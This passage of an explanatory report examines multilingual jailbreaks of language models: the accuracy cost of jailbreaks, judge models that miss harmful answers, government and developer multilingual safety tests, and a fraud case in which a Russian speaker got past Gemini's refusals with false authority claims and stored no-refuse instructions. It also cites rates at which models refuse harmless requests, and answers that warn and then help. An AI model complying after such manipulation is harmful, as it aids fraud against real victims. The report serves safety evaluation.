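| GPT-4 rating how harmful the reply is | 0.208 | 0.262 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 |

The two methods that only detect refusals did worst. On GPT-3.5, the phrase search tended to reverse the human ranking of the jailbreaks (rank correlation −0.394). Ifebi and colleagues and Ivanova count every non-refusal as a success, so their rates probably overstate how much useful help the models gave. The overstatement could be well below 0.48, though, because Souly and colleagues' sample included jailbreaks that scramble the text, which produce a lot of gibberish.

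Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, so they tested 37 jailbreaks, four of them translations, in two experiments where the models' willingness to answer was not a factor. In one, they applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, an open model whose developers had removed its refusal training. In the other, they applied them to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most often kept safety-trained models from refusing tended to produce the worst answers.

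Part of that trade-off may be an artefact of how Souly and colleagues measured non-refusal. They used the phrase search, their least accurate method, which counts gibberish as willingness to answer. A jailbreak that garbled every answer would therefore appear very effective at overcoming refusals and very damaging to answer quality. The drop in quality is real either way, but it offers developers little reassurance, because an attacker who used the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three safety-trained models.

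### The jailbreak tax

A convincing answer can still be wrong, and few human or machine judges have the expertise to check instructions for a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless biology questions and maths problems with known answers. For some tests they instructed or fine-tuned a model to refuse the whole subject. For others they reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drugs, which triggered the model's existing refusals. They then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers.

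If *A* is the model's normal accuracy and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is

(*A* − *J*) / *A*

Refusals don't enter into *J*, so the tax measures only how much worse the answers are.

The tax reached 92% for an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. Another of the eight attacks was translation, using Chinese, Serbian and Swahili. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 44.5% of the hardest competition maths problems. Translation cut that accuracy by more than 40%, to below 27%.

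Other attacks reduced accuracy very little. When the team fine-tuned the refusals away, for example, the model's accuracy largely returned. So refusal training hadn't destroyed the ability, and the loss under the earlier attack came from how it disguised the question. An attack's success rate also didn't predict how much accuracy the model would lose.

In one example, a jailbroken model wrote a detailed solution but arrived at 7 when the correct answer was 20. A judge that rewards specific and confident answers could easily have given that reply a high score.

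These results support the objection, but they don't show how large the tax is in the languages with the largest safety gaps. Swahili has several times as much web text as Zulu, so the tax in Zulu could well be higher. Translation may also do much less damage to a persuasive scam message than to a hard maths solution, which needs a chain of exact steps.

The evidence of weakness in these languages is more direct for small open models. Aziz and colleagues gave their three models a multiple-choice exam in Amharic, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. Scores ranged from 23% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. Models this weak are unlikely to give reliable technical instructions in those languages, whatever their refusal rates.

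The exam scores don't fully measure comprehension. Gemma scored only 28.9% in Swahili, yet it refused most of the harmful Swahili requests and only 1.0% of the harmless ones, so it must have understood much of what it read. Recognising that a request is about a crime is easier than passing an exam, and how the team ran the exam may also have lowered the scores.

### Whether better models lose less

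The usual reply to the objection is that models' weakness in small languages is temporary. Their answers should improve as they get better at these languages, and if refusals don't improve as quickly, the same safety gap will become more dangerous.

In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the jailbreak tax, the drop in accuracy caused by a jailbreak, was about as high for the largest model as for the others.

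A repeat on stronger models suggests the opposite. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models from Anthropic, their employer, using five sets of harmless biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. For each jailbreak, the researchers kept the best result from ten ways of posing the question, so the figures apply to an attacker who has put in some effort.

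The loss was larger where the questions needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across the models on the set that needed the most and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals still lost 40%. So a strong model may recall facts well under a jailbreak but still struggle to carry out a whole project.

The two studies used different attacks and different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Most of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and the weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it. A little-known language could plausibly work similarly, with the loss disappearing once the model can read it, but none of the 28 jailbreaks was plain translation. Nobody seems to have measured whether the loss from translation shrinks as models improve. Running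 Nikolić and colleagues' test in Zulu on successive versions of one model would answer the question.

The share of requests that produce a usable answer is the share the chatbot answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are correct and specific.

| | Requests answered | Answers correct and specific | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, English | 4% | 90% | 3.6% |
| Older model, Language B | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
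| Newer model, English | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Newer model, Language B | 20% | 70% | 14.0% |

The older model answers more than twelve times as many harmful requests in Language B as in English, but it gives only 1.4 times as many usable answers. An attacker would also have to find the one good answer in ten, which is hard without already knowing the subject. The newer model gives nearly three times as many usable answers in Language B as the older one, even though it refuses far more often. A study that measured only refusals would miss this increase and report great progress.

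A jailbreak text in English could still do better. If it gets answers to half the requests and 80% of those answers are usable, it produces usable answers to 40% of requests, well above either figure for Language B.

Multiplying the two shares is valid only if both come from the same set of requests. A general exam score can't replace the second share, because the requests a model answers may be easier or vaguer than the rest.

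### Judges that read the language badly

Most of the larger studies use a judge model to score answers, and that model may be as bad at Burmese as the one it is scoring. Government testers also found that how much judge models and humans disagreed varied by language. The remedy is to have people check a sample, which Aziz and colleagues did unusually well.

They took 600 replies, 100 from each of their six low-resource languages, half to harmful requests and half to harmless ones. Human annotators decided whether each reply was a refusal, and the team compared their decisions with those of the judge, GPT-4o-mini.

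| | Human: refusal | Human: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: refusal | 114 | 32 |
| Judge: not a refusal | 13 | 441 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 555 replies, or 92.5%. But most replies weren't refusals, so two raters who labelled at random in the same proportions would have agreed 64.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

(0.925 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648) = 0.787

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.630 in Burmese to 0.925 in Swahili, so an average across all six languages hides a real difference.

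These counts put rough limits on the error in the main result, a harmful refusal rate of 43.9% in low-resource languages. The sample has 300 replies to harmful requests. If these include all 32 replies the judge wrongly marked as refusals and none of the 13 refusals it missed, the reported rate is 10.7 points too high. In the opposite case, it is 4.3 points too low. The true rate should therefore lie between about 33% and 48%, leaving aside sampling error. Even the upper limit is about 40 points below the 87.9% rate in high-resource languages.

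The audit's annotators relied on machine translations of the replies, so a bad translation could have misled them. The judge was also instructed to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal. High agreement therefore shows that the judge applied this rule consistently, but not whether the replies were useful.

Aziz and colleagues also didn't audit the high- and medium-resource languages, where the choice of judge greatly affects the results in a few cases. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with PolyGuard, a guard model, Llama's harmful refusal rate rose by 38 points in Japanese and 45 points in Korean, to about 95% in both. Llama's surprisingly poor result in Japanese may therefore be mostly due to the judge. Without human labels for those replies, there's no way to tell which judge was right.

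PolyGuard doesn't cover the low-resource languages, but a second guard model, Qwen3Guard, covers four of them. Scoring the answers in those four languages with Qwen3Guard changed each model's average refusal rate for harmful requests by less than 4 points, so the large gap remains. It also raised the measured refusal rate for harmless requests, by 12 points for Qwen. By the Qwen3Guard scores, the models were less selective about what they refused in these languages than the original scores suggest.

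Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, avoided both judges and garbled replies. They were measuring sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. Instead of letting the model write, they gave it two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and checked which was more probable. For a reply *y* of *N* tokens to a prompt *x*, the score is the average log-probability per token:

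S(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*) × Σ log P(*t*ᵢ | *x*, earlier tokens)

Two people fluent in each of the 38 languages checked samples of the translated prompts and replies. All six models preferred the agreeing reply more often in the languages with the least data than in high-resource ones, by 11 to 36 points.

A model that couldn't understand the text might choose the agreeing reply about half the time, so a rise towards 50% could simply reflect a failure to understand. Several models chose it more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics, which is harder to explain that way. The method could work for refusals too, but it measures which reply a model is more likely to choose, so it can't show whether the model could write a useful one itself.

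### Translations and single runs

A request can lose its harmful meaning in translation, as when the question about laundering money became one about washing banknotes. The usual check is to translate the request back into English and measure how close it is to the original. When Aziz and colleagues did this, their harmful requests scored 93 to 96 out of 100 for similarity in the high-resource languages and 88 to 94 in the low-resource ones.

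The small decline in similarity can't easily explain the drop in refusals. Amharic and Japanese scored 92.1 and 93.2, but Qwen refused 4.4% of the harmful requests in Amharic and 80.8% in Japanese. Still, a high score doesn't guarantee that any particular request was translated correctly, since one wrong word can make a request harmless while barely changing its score. Aziz and colleagues also acknowledge that the check doesn't measure whether a translation sounds natural.

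A better scoring rule can change a study's conclusion. Marx and Dunaiski sorted replies into harmful, harmless and unrelated. Language significantly affected the mix of the three (*p* < 0.001) but not the harmful share alone. With only two categories, researchers could have mistaken a change in unrelated replies for a change in safety.

Many studies also send each request only once, although a model's answers vary. Souly and colleagues got three different answers from GPT-4 even with its randomness setting at zero. Over hundreds of requests, much of this variation averages out. But repeated runs are still needed to tell whether a 20% success rate means that a fifth of the requests always work or that every request works a fifth of the time. In the second case, someone who sent a request five times would have a 67% chance of getting at least one answer.

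Aziz and colleagues had the models pick the most probable token at every step, which makes a run easier to reproduce but doesn't show how often a model would refuse under ordinary, more random settings. They also stopped each reply at 128 tokens. Models tend to split words in low-resource languages into more tokens, so the judge probably saw less of the answer in those languages than in English.

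### Harms missing from English lists

Even a perfect translation of an English list of test questions covers only the dangers its English-speaking writers thought of. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Inuwa-Dutse in 2025, in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. A list translated from English is unlikely to include questions about those products. The answer was dangerous because it was wrong, so a test that looks for accurate help with a crime would also have missed it.

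Lists with local content can give very different results. IndoSafety is a collection of harmful requests that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. It covers subjects such as regional separatism and religious sensitivities. The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused only 6.0%, 14.9% and 16.2% of these requests.

The difference between those figures and the 87.9% for high-resource languages is not a reliable measure of the effect of language, because IndoSafety also covers misleading information and over-reliance on chatbots, where a good answer may correct or caution the user instead of refusing. Finding out how much of the difference comes from language would require translating IndoSafety into English and running it on the same models.

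## Tests by governments and developers, and the languages they leave out

Most academic teams use machine translation for their requests and a model to judge the answers. Governments can have native speakers do both, and developers can test their own products with the safeguards on or off, so their tests should in principle be the best evidence available. So far, though, these tests cover few of the languages that have little web text, and the largest government test found a much smaller safety gap than experiments in those languages did.

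### The joint government test

By February 2025, government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom had jointly tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work. Both models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results under the names Model A and Model B and does not reveal which is which.

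The full English list had 699 prompts in five categories:

| Category | Prompts | What a model should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | Breaking its instructions, such as revealing a password it was told to keep |
| Privacy | 148 | Disclosing private or sensitive information |
| Intellectual property | 100 | Helping with plagiarism or piracy |
| Violent crime | 100 | Encouraging or enabling murder and the like |
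| Non-violent crime | 100 | Helping with money laundering, tax evasion and the like |

The other nine languages were Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The teams combined machine and human translation, and native speakers checked the results. Vij and colleagues report over 6,000 translated prompts, which matches nine full translations (6,291). But the Cantonese and Farsi teams used only 148 and 248 prompts, so the number tested was probably closer to 5,300.

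A third model judged every answer, followed by a human annotator, whose verdict counted where the two disagreed. The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that were safe and relevant. A model could therefore score well without refusing, for instance by steering the user towards something legal.

Averaged across languages, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. No language fell below 80% for Model A or 60% for Model B, and every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The two models differed about as much as the languages did. In Swahili they differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, which fits the wide spread between models that Aziz and colleagues found in the same language.

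A gap of 10 to 15 percentage points can still mean a large increase in risk. If 90% of answers are acceptable in English and 78% in another language, the share of unacceptable answers has more than doubled, from 10% to 22%.

### The weakest category

Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest of the five categories in every language, and especially outside English. Protection of intellectual property was the strongest in most of them. The chapters by the national teams contain some of the underlying rates:

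| Acceptable answers | One model | The other |
|---|---|---|
| English, jailbreaking | 73.7% | 77% |
| Japanese, jailbreaking | 36.3% | 67% |
| Mandarin, jailbreaking | 65% | 67% |
| Japanese, 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| French, everything except jailbreaking | over 90% | over 90% |

The English and Japanese jailbreaking rates come from the Japanese team. They show worse results than the main report, in which Japanese, Korean and Swahili each fell to about 50% for at least one model. In both, the drop from English is far larger than 15 points, so the overall figure hides a serious weakness in one category.

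The Korean team also counted 98 cases in which a jailbreak worked in Korean but failed in English, and 29 in which it worked in English but failed in Korean. If both models received all 251 prompts, the net gap is about 14 percentage points. A split this lopsided is very unlikely to be due to chance.

French was the exception, with an average gap of about 1 point from English. But that average combined a deficit of 8 to 10 points on jailbreaking with a lead of 6 to 8 points on one set of privacy questions. The French results also ranged from above 90% acceptable to 20%, depending on the type of jailbreak.

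These jailbreaking prompts differ from the translated requests in the academic experiments. Most of them test whether a model will break a rule it has just received, and the attacker is often trying to extract a made-up password. The organisers also put the rule and the attack into a single message, whereas a real product would normally keep the developer's instructions separate. The low rates show that the models follow rules less reliably outside English, but they don't measure how often the models would help with a real crime.

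English did worse than other languages on privacy. It scored about 8 points below the best of them for Model A and 14 points below for Model B, but the best of several results will look good partly by luck. In a smaller comparison by the Japanese team, on 48 questions, 91.7% of answers were acceptable in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer.

### Answers that warn and then help

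Models often opened with a warning and then gave some of the requested help anyway. Annotators saw this especially in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, but also in English and French. When asked in French how to remove a shop's security tag from a shirt, one model replied that doing so without permission was illegal and then listed methods. In Malay, responses sometimes began with an explicit refusal, immediately followed by the requested help.

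The judge model missed many of these answers, apparently because it took the warning as a sign of safety. The Japanese team published enough detail to measure the problem. Combining their figures for the two models, on 400 prompts each, gives this:

| Japanese answers | Human: acceptable | Human: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 689 | 59 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 52 |

The judge and the human agreed on 92.6% of the answers, but the judge passed 59 of the 111 answers (53%) that the human rejected. A study that relied on this judge would have reported 6.5% unacceptable answers in Japanese instead of 13.9%. A larger sample wouldn't have fixed this, because all the errors went in the same direction.

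The judge missed an even larger number of refusals, 159 of the 376 that the human found. In Farsi, it tended to detect a refusal only at the start of an answer, but the models often gave reasons before refusing. The Farsi annotator thought this order might reflect politeness, since a blunt no can seem rude.

Overall, the human and the judge disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. Much of the disagreement was probably about refusals. In French, for example, the two agreed on acceptability 97% of the time.

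The true disagreement may be larger, because the annotators in Japan could see the judge's verdict and the model's name before deciding, and may have gone along with the judge in doubtful cases. Four Korean reviewers also often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

At least one of the judge's mistakes seems to depend on culture. A prompt asked for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The hero had a Western name in the English version and an Afghan one in the Farsi version. The judge flagged only the Farsi version as endorsing illegal weapons. One pair of stories can't establish a bias, but finding this kind of error requires a Farsi speaker.

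### Why the government gap looks smaller

The choice of languages is much of the reason the gap was only 10 to 15%. Most of the nine have at least a fair amount of web text. Swahili and Telugu were the main exceptions, and the test included no language with as little as Zulu, Yoruba or Amharic. Aziz and colleagues found a drop of only 9 points between their high- and medium-resource languages, so a gap of this size is about what we would expect from the academic results.

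The results for Cantonese and Farsi looked better than they would have on the full list of prompts, because neither team translated the jailbreaking prompts. The Cantonese team also left out both categories of crime. Of 496 answers, the Farsi annotator reported 21 that were unacceptable only in Farsi and six that were equally unacceptable in both languages. This implies that about 95% were acceptable, which is well above the average for either model, but the test was much easier.

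The scoring also narrowed the measured gap. Some prompts were harmless, so a model with no safeguards could do well on them in any language. Annotators also often accepted garbled or off-topic answers because they contained nothing dangerous, which accounted for many of the "harmless" labels in Telugu. One Telugu answer to a question about a Japanese man's family turned into an account of a film star. Ivanova would have counted that answer as compliance and Deng and colleagues would have counted it as invalid, but here it could count as safe.

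The annotator for Telugu sensibly objected to this, because a model that doesn't understand a language should say so, and these two almost never did.

Warnings also complicated the human scoring. One model gave a disclaimer, then details that would help someone make fake videos of a public figure. The Cantonese annotator marked the answer as acceptable, as the guidelines required, but questioned the rule. Annotators for other languages rejected answers with this pattern, so verdicts may not be fully comparable across languages.

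The models also often replied in English. One did so for more than 75% of the Telugu prompts, and English replies made up 62% of the output on one Japanese test. The models may apply refusals learned in English more easily when they reply in English, which would raise the scores, but nobody tested this. Replying in English didn't always lead to a refusal. Both models refused an English question about a deceptive advertising campaign, but when asked in Telugu, one answered it step by step in English.

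Finally, the models were larger than most of those in the academic comparisons. Gemma 2 27B has three times as many parameters as Gemma-2-9B, which was already the most robust of the three models Aziz and colleagues tested. Because the government test included only two models, their quality could easily have changed the results by several points.

Translation errors could have moved the results in either direction. In one prompt about imitating someone's handwriting, the Malay version used "copy" where the English used "forge".

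The government test mostly measured a different range of languages with a more forgiving rule, so it doesn't contradict the large gaps in low-resource languages. Its clearest contribution is the human labelling, which shows that a judge model can miss about half the harmful answers even in Japanese, a language with abundant text.

### What developers publish

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a long document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports tests using harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, across 16 areas of its usage policy. Anthropic switched off the extra safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring, so the results measure the model's behavior without them.

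| Pooled over seven languages | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Opus 5 with the instructions used on claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 97.46% | 0.35% |
| Opus 4.8 with the instructions used on claude.ai | 98.79% | 0.55% |

These are very good results on both measures. Anthropic says the slight decline from Opus 4.8 came mainly from answers about illegal drugs and eating disorders, which sometimes gave too much practical detail. It has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have their own card.

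A pooled rate can hide differences between languages. Opus 5 gave harmful answers to 3.66% of requests across the test's seven languages. If each language had the same number of requests, that rate could result from failure rates of 2% in English and about 4% in each of the other six. It could also result from a failure rate of almost 26% in one language and zero in the others, although that is very unlikely.

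Earlier results show how much an average can conceal. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, took another team's published safety scores for ten languages and added the lowest score for each model:

| Model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 |

ChatGPT had the best average safety score, but PaLM-2, a Google model, was safer in its worst language than ChatGPT was in its own. Vicuna, an open model, scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. All three models scored lowest in either Bengali or Japanese.

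None of Anthropic's seven languages is low-resource, so even a complete breakdown of this test would reveal nothing about Swahili or Yoruba.

These results also don't show how well the guard works in other languages. Anthropic tested its cyber safeguards separately, using an automated attacker and outside specialists. One firm spent roughly 100 hours trying to get past them and completed a single task, and another spent about 16 hours without success. Anthropic's account gives the methods and hours but not the languages, so the tests may have been only in English.

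OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the company's newest flagship model handles difficult unsafe requests better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. Some of those requests came from real use, which probably includes many languages. But if most of that use is in a few languages, the model could improve overall without improving in the others.

Developers' public reports have tended to include little about safety work in languages other than English. In a 2025 survey of top-ranked models on a popular leaderboard, Yong and colleagues found 24 models with system reports, and 20 of those models offered broad multilingual support. Only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Companies may do such work without publishing it, but outsiders have no way to check.

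### What researchers study

The survey's main subject was academic work. Its annotators collected nearly 300 papers from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language technology, and discarded 28% as unrelated to safety. They sorted the rest by language:

| Year | English only | Other or several languages | Share not English-only |
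|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

Safety research expanded quickly, while its neglect of languages other than English stayed about the same. The survey describes the imbalance as growing, and in absolute terms it did, from five papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the share of papers that went beyond English held roughly steady or grew slightly, and the early years have too few papers to show a trend.

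Mandarin was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Smaller languages usually appeared only in large comparisons. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper, which covered about 30 languages and so had little room for what is distinctive about each. Half of the English-only papers did not mention that their results were for English.

The survey covers only papers whose abstracts contain "safe" or "safety", so it will have missed some work on toxicity or bias that uses neither word. The researchers chose computational linguistics conferences because they expected the widest range of languages there, and they left out the major machine-learning conferences. The field as a whole may well therefore be more English-centred than these figures suggest.

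Lemofouet and colleagues searched for studies of safety in low-resource languages and kept 50 of roughly 1,500 records. Their review lists several benchmarks for South and Southeast Asian languages but only three for African ones: one on refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, one based on African policies, and one that mainly concerns truthfulness. A biased search can't easily explain the shortage, because the search terms included "African languages" and the names of four of them.

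The review covers only work published in English, so it would miss local research in French, Portuguese or Swahili. It could also have missed some English papers, because a keyword filter removed more than 1,000 records before anyone judged them individually, and a language model then did the next round of screening.

Most benchmarks still start from English prompts, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. In late 2024, Singapore's regulator instead invited over 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in models' answers, and they found more than 1,000. Speakers of other languages could search for harmful answers about crime in the same way.

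### Too few experts, and test questions that are dangerous themselves

A developer can't tell whether a change to a model has fixed its refusals in Hausa if nobody tests the model in Hausa. This lack of testing is one reason the gap persists, along with the shortage of training data. Public testing may have improved safety in the languages it covered, since GPT-4's high rate of harmful answers in Zulu in 2023 didn't recur in later commercial models, but general progress in those models could explain that equally well.

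Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief. By Joshi and colleagues' counts, the 25 languages with the most data have about 4.1 billion speakers, so a benchmark with 20 well-chosen languages could cover around half of the world's population. The problem is therefore smaller for ordinary users than the language count makes it look, but the number of speakers is irrelevant to an attacker.

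Tests of whether chatbots will help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks are especially concentrated in English. The government exercise included no tests on weapons of mass destruction, and even its relatively simple prompts took a lot of work. Running a full set of 699 prompts on two models produced 1,398 answers to read in each language. One person did all the annotation in each of Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

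Grading an answer about a pathogen takes a native speaker who is also a biologist. The Frontier Model Forum argues that fluency alone isn't enough, because the test should measure uplift, meaning how much more users can do with the model than without it. That requires a baseline for each language, showing what a person could find by searching the web in that language. Such a baseline works for someone who reads only that language, but it would exaggerate what the model adds for a criminal who can also search in English.

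Realistic test questions may also contain technical details that would help an attacker, so each additional translator, annotation platform or translation service is another place where those details could leak. Export controls may restrict which countries' citizens can read the material. For the government test, the Canadian team translated prompts with Microsoft's translator inside Excel, partly for data security. That seems reasonable for questions about tax evasion, but the brief warns against sending weapons material through unvetted translation services.

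Publishing a test can spoil it, and even a new translation of an English benchmark may be compromised if the model was trained on the original. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends keeping test sets private and replacing them regularly. But outside researchers can't repeat a private test, so they have to trust the developer's summary.

Since nobody can test everything, the brief proposes three tiers of coverage:

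- full testing for high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of threat actors, diversity and available resources
- basic testing for a second group
- a minimum safety standard, plus some targeted research, for low-resource languages

On its own, this scheme would give the least testing to the languages with the largest known gaps. The brief partly addresses this by recommending broader language coverage in jailbreak tests, since attackers can use any language. This seems feasible because checking whether a model refused requires a competent speaker but not a weapons expert. Developers could run simple refusal tests in a hundred languages and use specialists only for those where refusals fail.

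It also recommends that evaluators publish results by language and validate judge models separately in each one. Anthropic is a member of the Forum, but the table in its card, which came out the same month, pools results instead of reporting them by language.

### The New Delhi commitments

Governments have asked for more tests of this kind but haven't required them. At a summit in India in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The commitments are voluntary (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

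One of the two commitments concerns data on how people use AI, and the other concerns languages. India's technology ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, describes the language commitment as collaboration on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. Kakkar and Thakur (2026), in *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all*, read it more strongly, as a clear though nonbinding requirement that developers carry out multilingual evaluations.

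Under the ministry's wording, a company could keep its promise by contributing to a shared dataset, without publishing any refusal rates. The stated aim is also for AI systems to be effective across languages. A signatory could pursue that by making its model better at Yoruba, but unless its refusals also improved, its harmful answers in Yoruba would become more useful too.

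## Reported criminal cases

Criminals may use a language other than English with a chatbot for three reasons. They may switch languages because the chatbot refuses the request in English. They may want something translated, such as a friendly message to a victim who speaks another language. Or they may be writing in the language they know best.

A multilingual jailbreak means switching languages to avoid a refusal. Asking for a translation or writing in one's own language doesn't count. To show that a multilingual jailbreak took place, an investigator needs evidence that the chatbot refuses the same request in English. Otherwise, a chatbot that gave a harmful answer to a Russian message might have given it in any language. Companies have described crimes in which the prompts were in Russian, Spanish, Korean or Chinese, but without publishing how the chatbot responded to the same requests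 in English.

### The Patriot Bait campaign

*One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* (2026), by the security company Trend Micro, makes the most explicit claim that a criminal profited from the gap. It describes "Patriot Bait", a fraud campaign that one Russian speaker ran with the help of Gemini, Google's AI model. The company says it discovered the campaign in May 2026, when the man accidentally left his working files exposed. It also says it first told its subscribers about the research in February, but that account can't have covered everything because part of the campaign began in April.

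The man posed as a patriotic American veteran on Telegram. He opened his channel in February 2021, a month after the US Capitol riot, and aimed it at supporters of Donald Trump and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. At first he mostly forwarded posts that promoted dubious cryptocurrencies, and later posted links to news stories. He started using AI-generated images in September 2025 and then had Gemini write the posts. The channel had about 17,000 subscribers when Trend Micro examined it.

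Gemini also did much of his technical work. In one 16-hour session, it set up servers, debugged code and helped him build the program that wrote and published the posts. He paid almost nothing because he used 73 access keys that he had probably stolen from other customers. When he woke up after the session, he found that the program had posted every 20 minutes all night, with Russian slang in the English posts.

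Trend Micro's findings include some real damage and several plans that came to little:

| Activity | What the man did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | Had Gemini suggest likely passwords for website administrators | Cracked 29 administrator accounts |
| Fake cryptocurrency wallet | Sent subscribers a remote-access program under a false name | Emptied at least one victim's wallet |
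| Company break-in | No details published | Got into at least one company |
| Sale of a new token, HYPE | Announced the sale | No meaningful return |
| Chatbot for followers | Launched it in April 2026 | Not working when Trend Micro examined it |
| Pump-and-dump | Asked Gemini about possible earnings | No completed cycle reported |

In a pump-and-dump, a promoter buys a cheap asset, talks up its price and sells to the people who believed him. For example, he might buy a million tokens at 1 cent each, for $10,000. His followers' buying then raises the price to 5 cents. When he sells all his tokens, the sale pushes the price back down, so he gets an average of 3 cents each, or $30,000. His $20,000 profit comes from the followers, who now own tokens that few people want. The scheme works best with an obscure token, because a small group of buyers can move its price.

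That explains why the man asked Gemini how much one pump-and-dump cycle would earn once his chatbot had 5,000 active users. Trend Micro doesn't report that the chatbot ever reached that number. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* nevertheless opens by listing pump-and-dump schemes among the things he ran, but later describes only the planning.

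Gemini also contributed more to some of the actual harm than to the rest. It clearly helped with the 29 accounts, which belonged to weapons retailers, law offices and medical practices, among others. But the fake wallet was a commercial remote-access program that he had renamed, and Trend Micro does not describe Gemini playing any part in emptying the victim's real wallet. The company also credits AI with the channel's 17,000 subscribers, but the channel was more than four years old when he started using AI, and the company does not say how many subscribers it already had.

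### Whether Russian made the difference

Trend Micro says the man got past Gemini's safeguards through "jailbreaking and non-English prompting". The evidence for jailbreaking is good. He falsely claimed authority and stored instructions for the model not to refuse. Gemini then answered his question about pump-and-dump earnings without objecting, and in another conversation it described how call centres defraud elderly people in North America.

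The evidence for the second half is much weaker. In its step-by-step explanation of how the safeguards failed, Trend Micro mentions the false claim and the stored instructions but not the language, which it brings up only in the summary and closing discussion. The company does not report trying the same requests on Gemini in English.

Russian is also unlikely to have had a large effect, since the experiments found only a small gap for high-resource languages. A small average gap could still have let a few of his requests through, but the stored instructions applied to everything he asked and are enough to explain Gemini's behaviour.

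Trend Micro says that he wrote in Russian while the model reasoned and replied in English. The company quotes his chat messages in Russian with a translation, but it quotes the standing instructions for the channel's posts only in English. If those instructions were written in English, the part of the campaign that most people saw was produced with English prompts.

Sending each harmful request to Gemini in Russian and in English, with and without the stored instructions, could settle the question. If the model refused in both languages without the instructions and answered in both with them, his use of Russian made no difference. If it answered in Russian but refused in English, Trend Micro would be right. The company had the man's files, so it may have had most of the material for this test. Google may have changed the model since then, so a test today might show little about the version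 he used.

To support its claim, Trend Micro cites its own earlier research, which it says shows that safeguards are inconsistent across languages. In *Unmanaged AI Adoption and the Risks to Enterprises*, Hagen, Kropotov and colleagues put more than 800 provocative questions to almost 100 models. The questions, such as which country's flag belongs on Crimea, dealt with regional bias, censorship, and restrictions based on a user's location. The study didn't test whether models help criminals, though its topics are reasonable ones for a company to study before putting a chatbot on its website.

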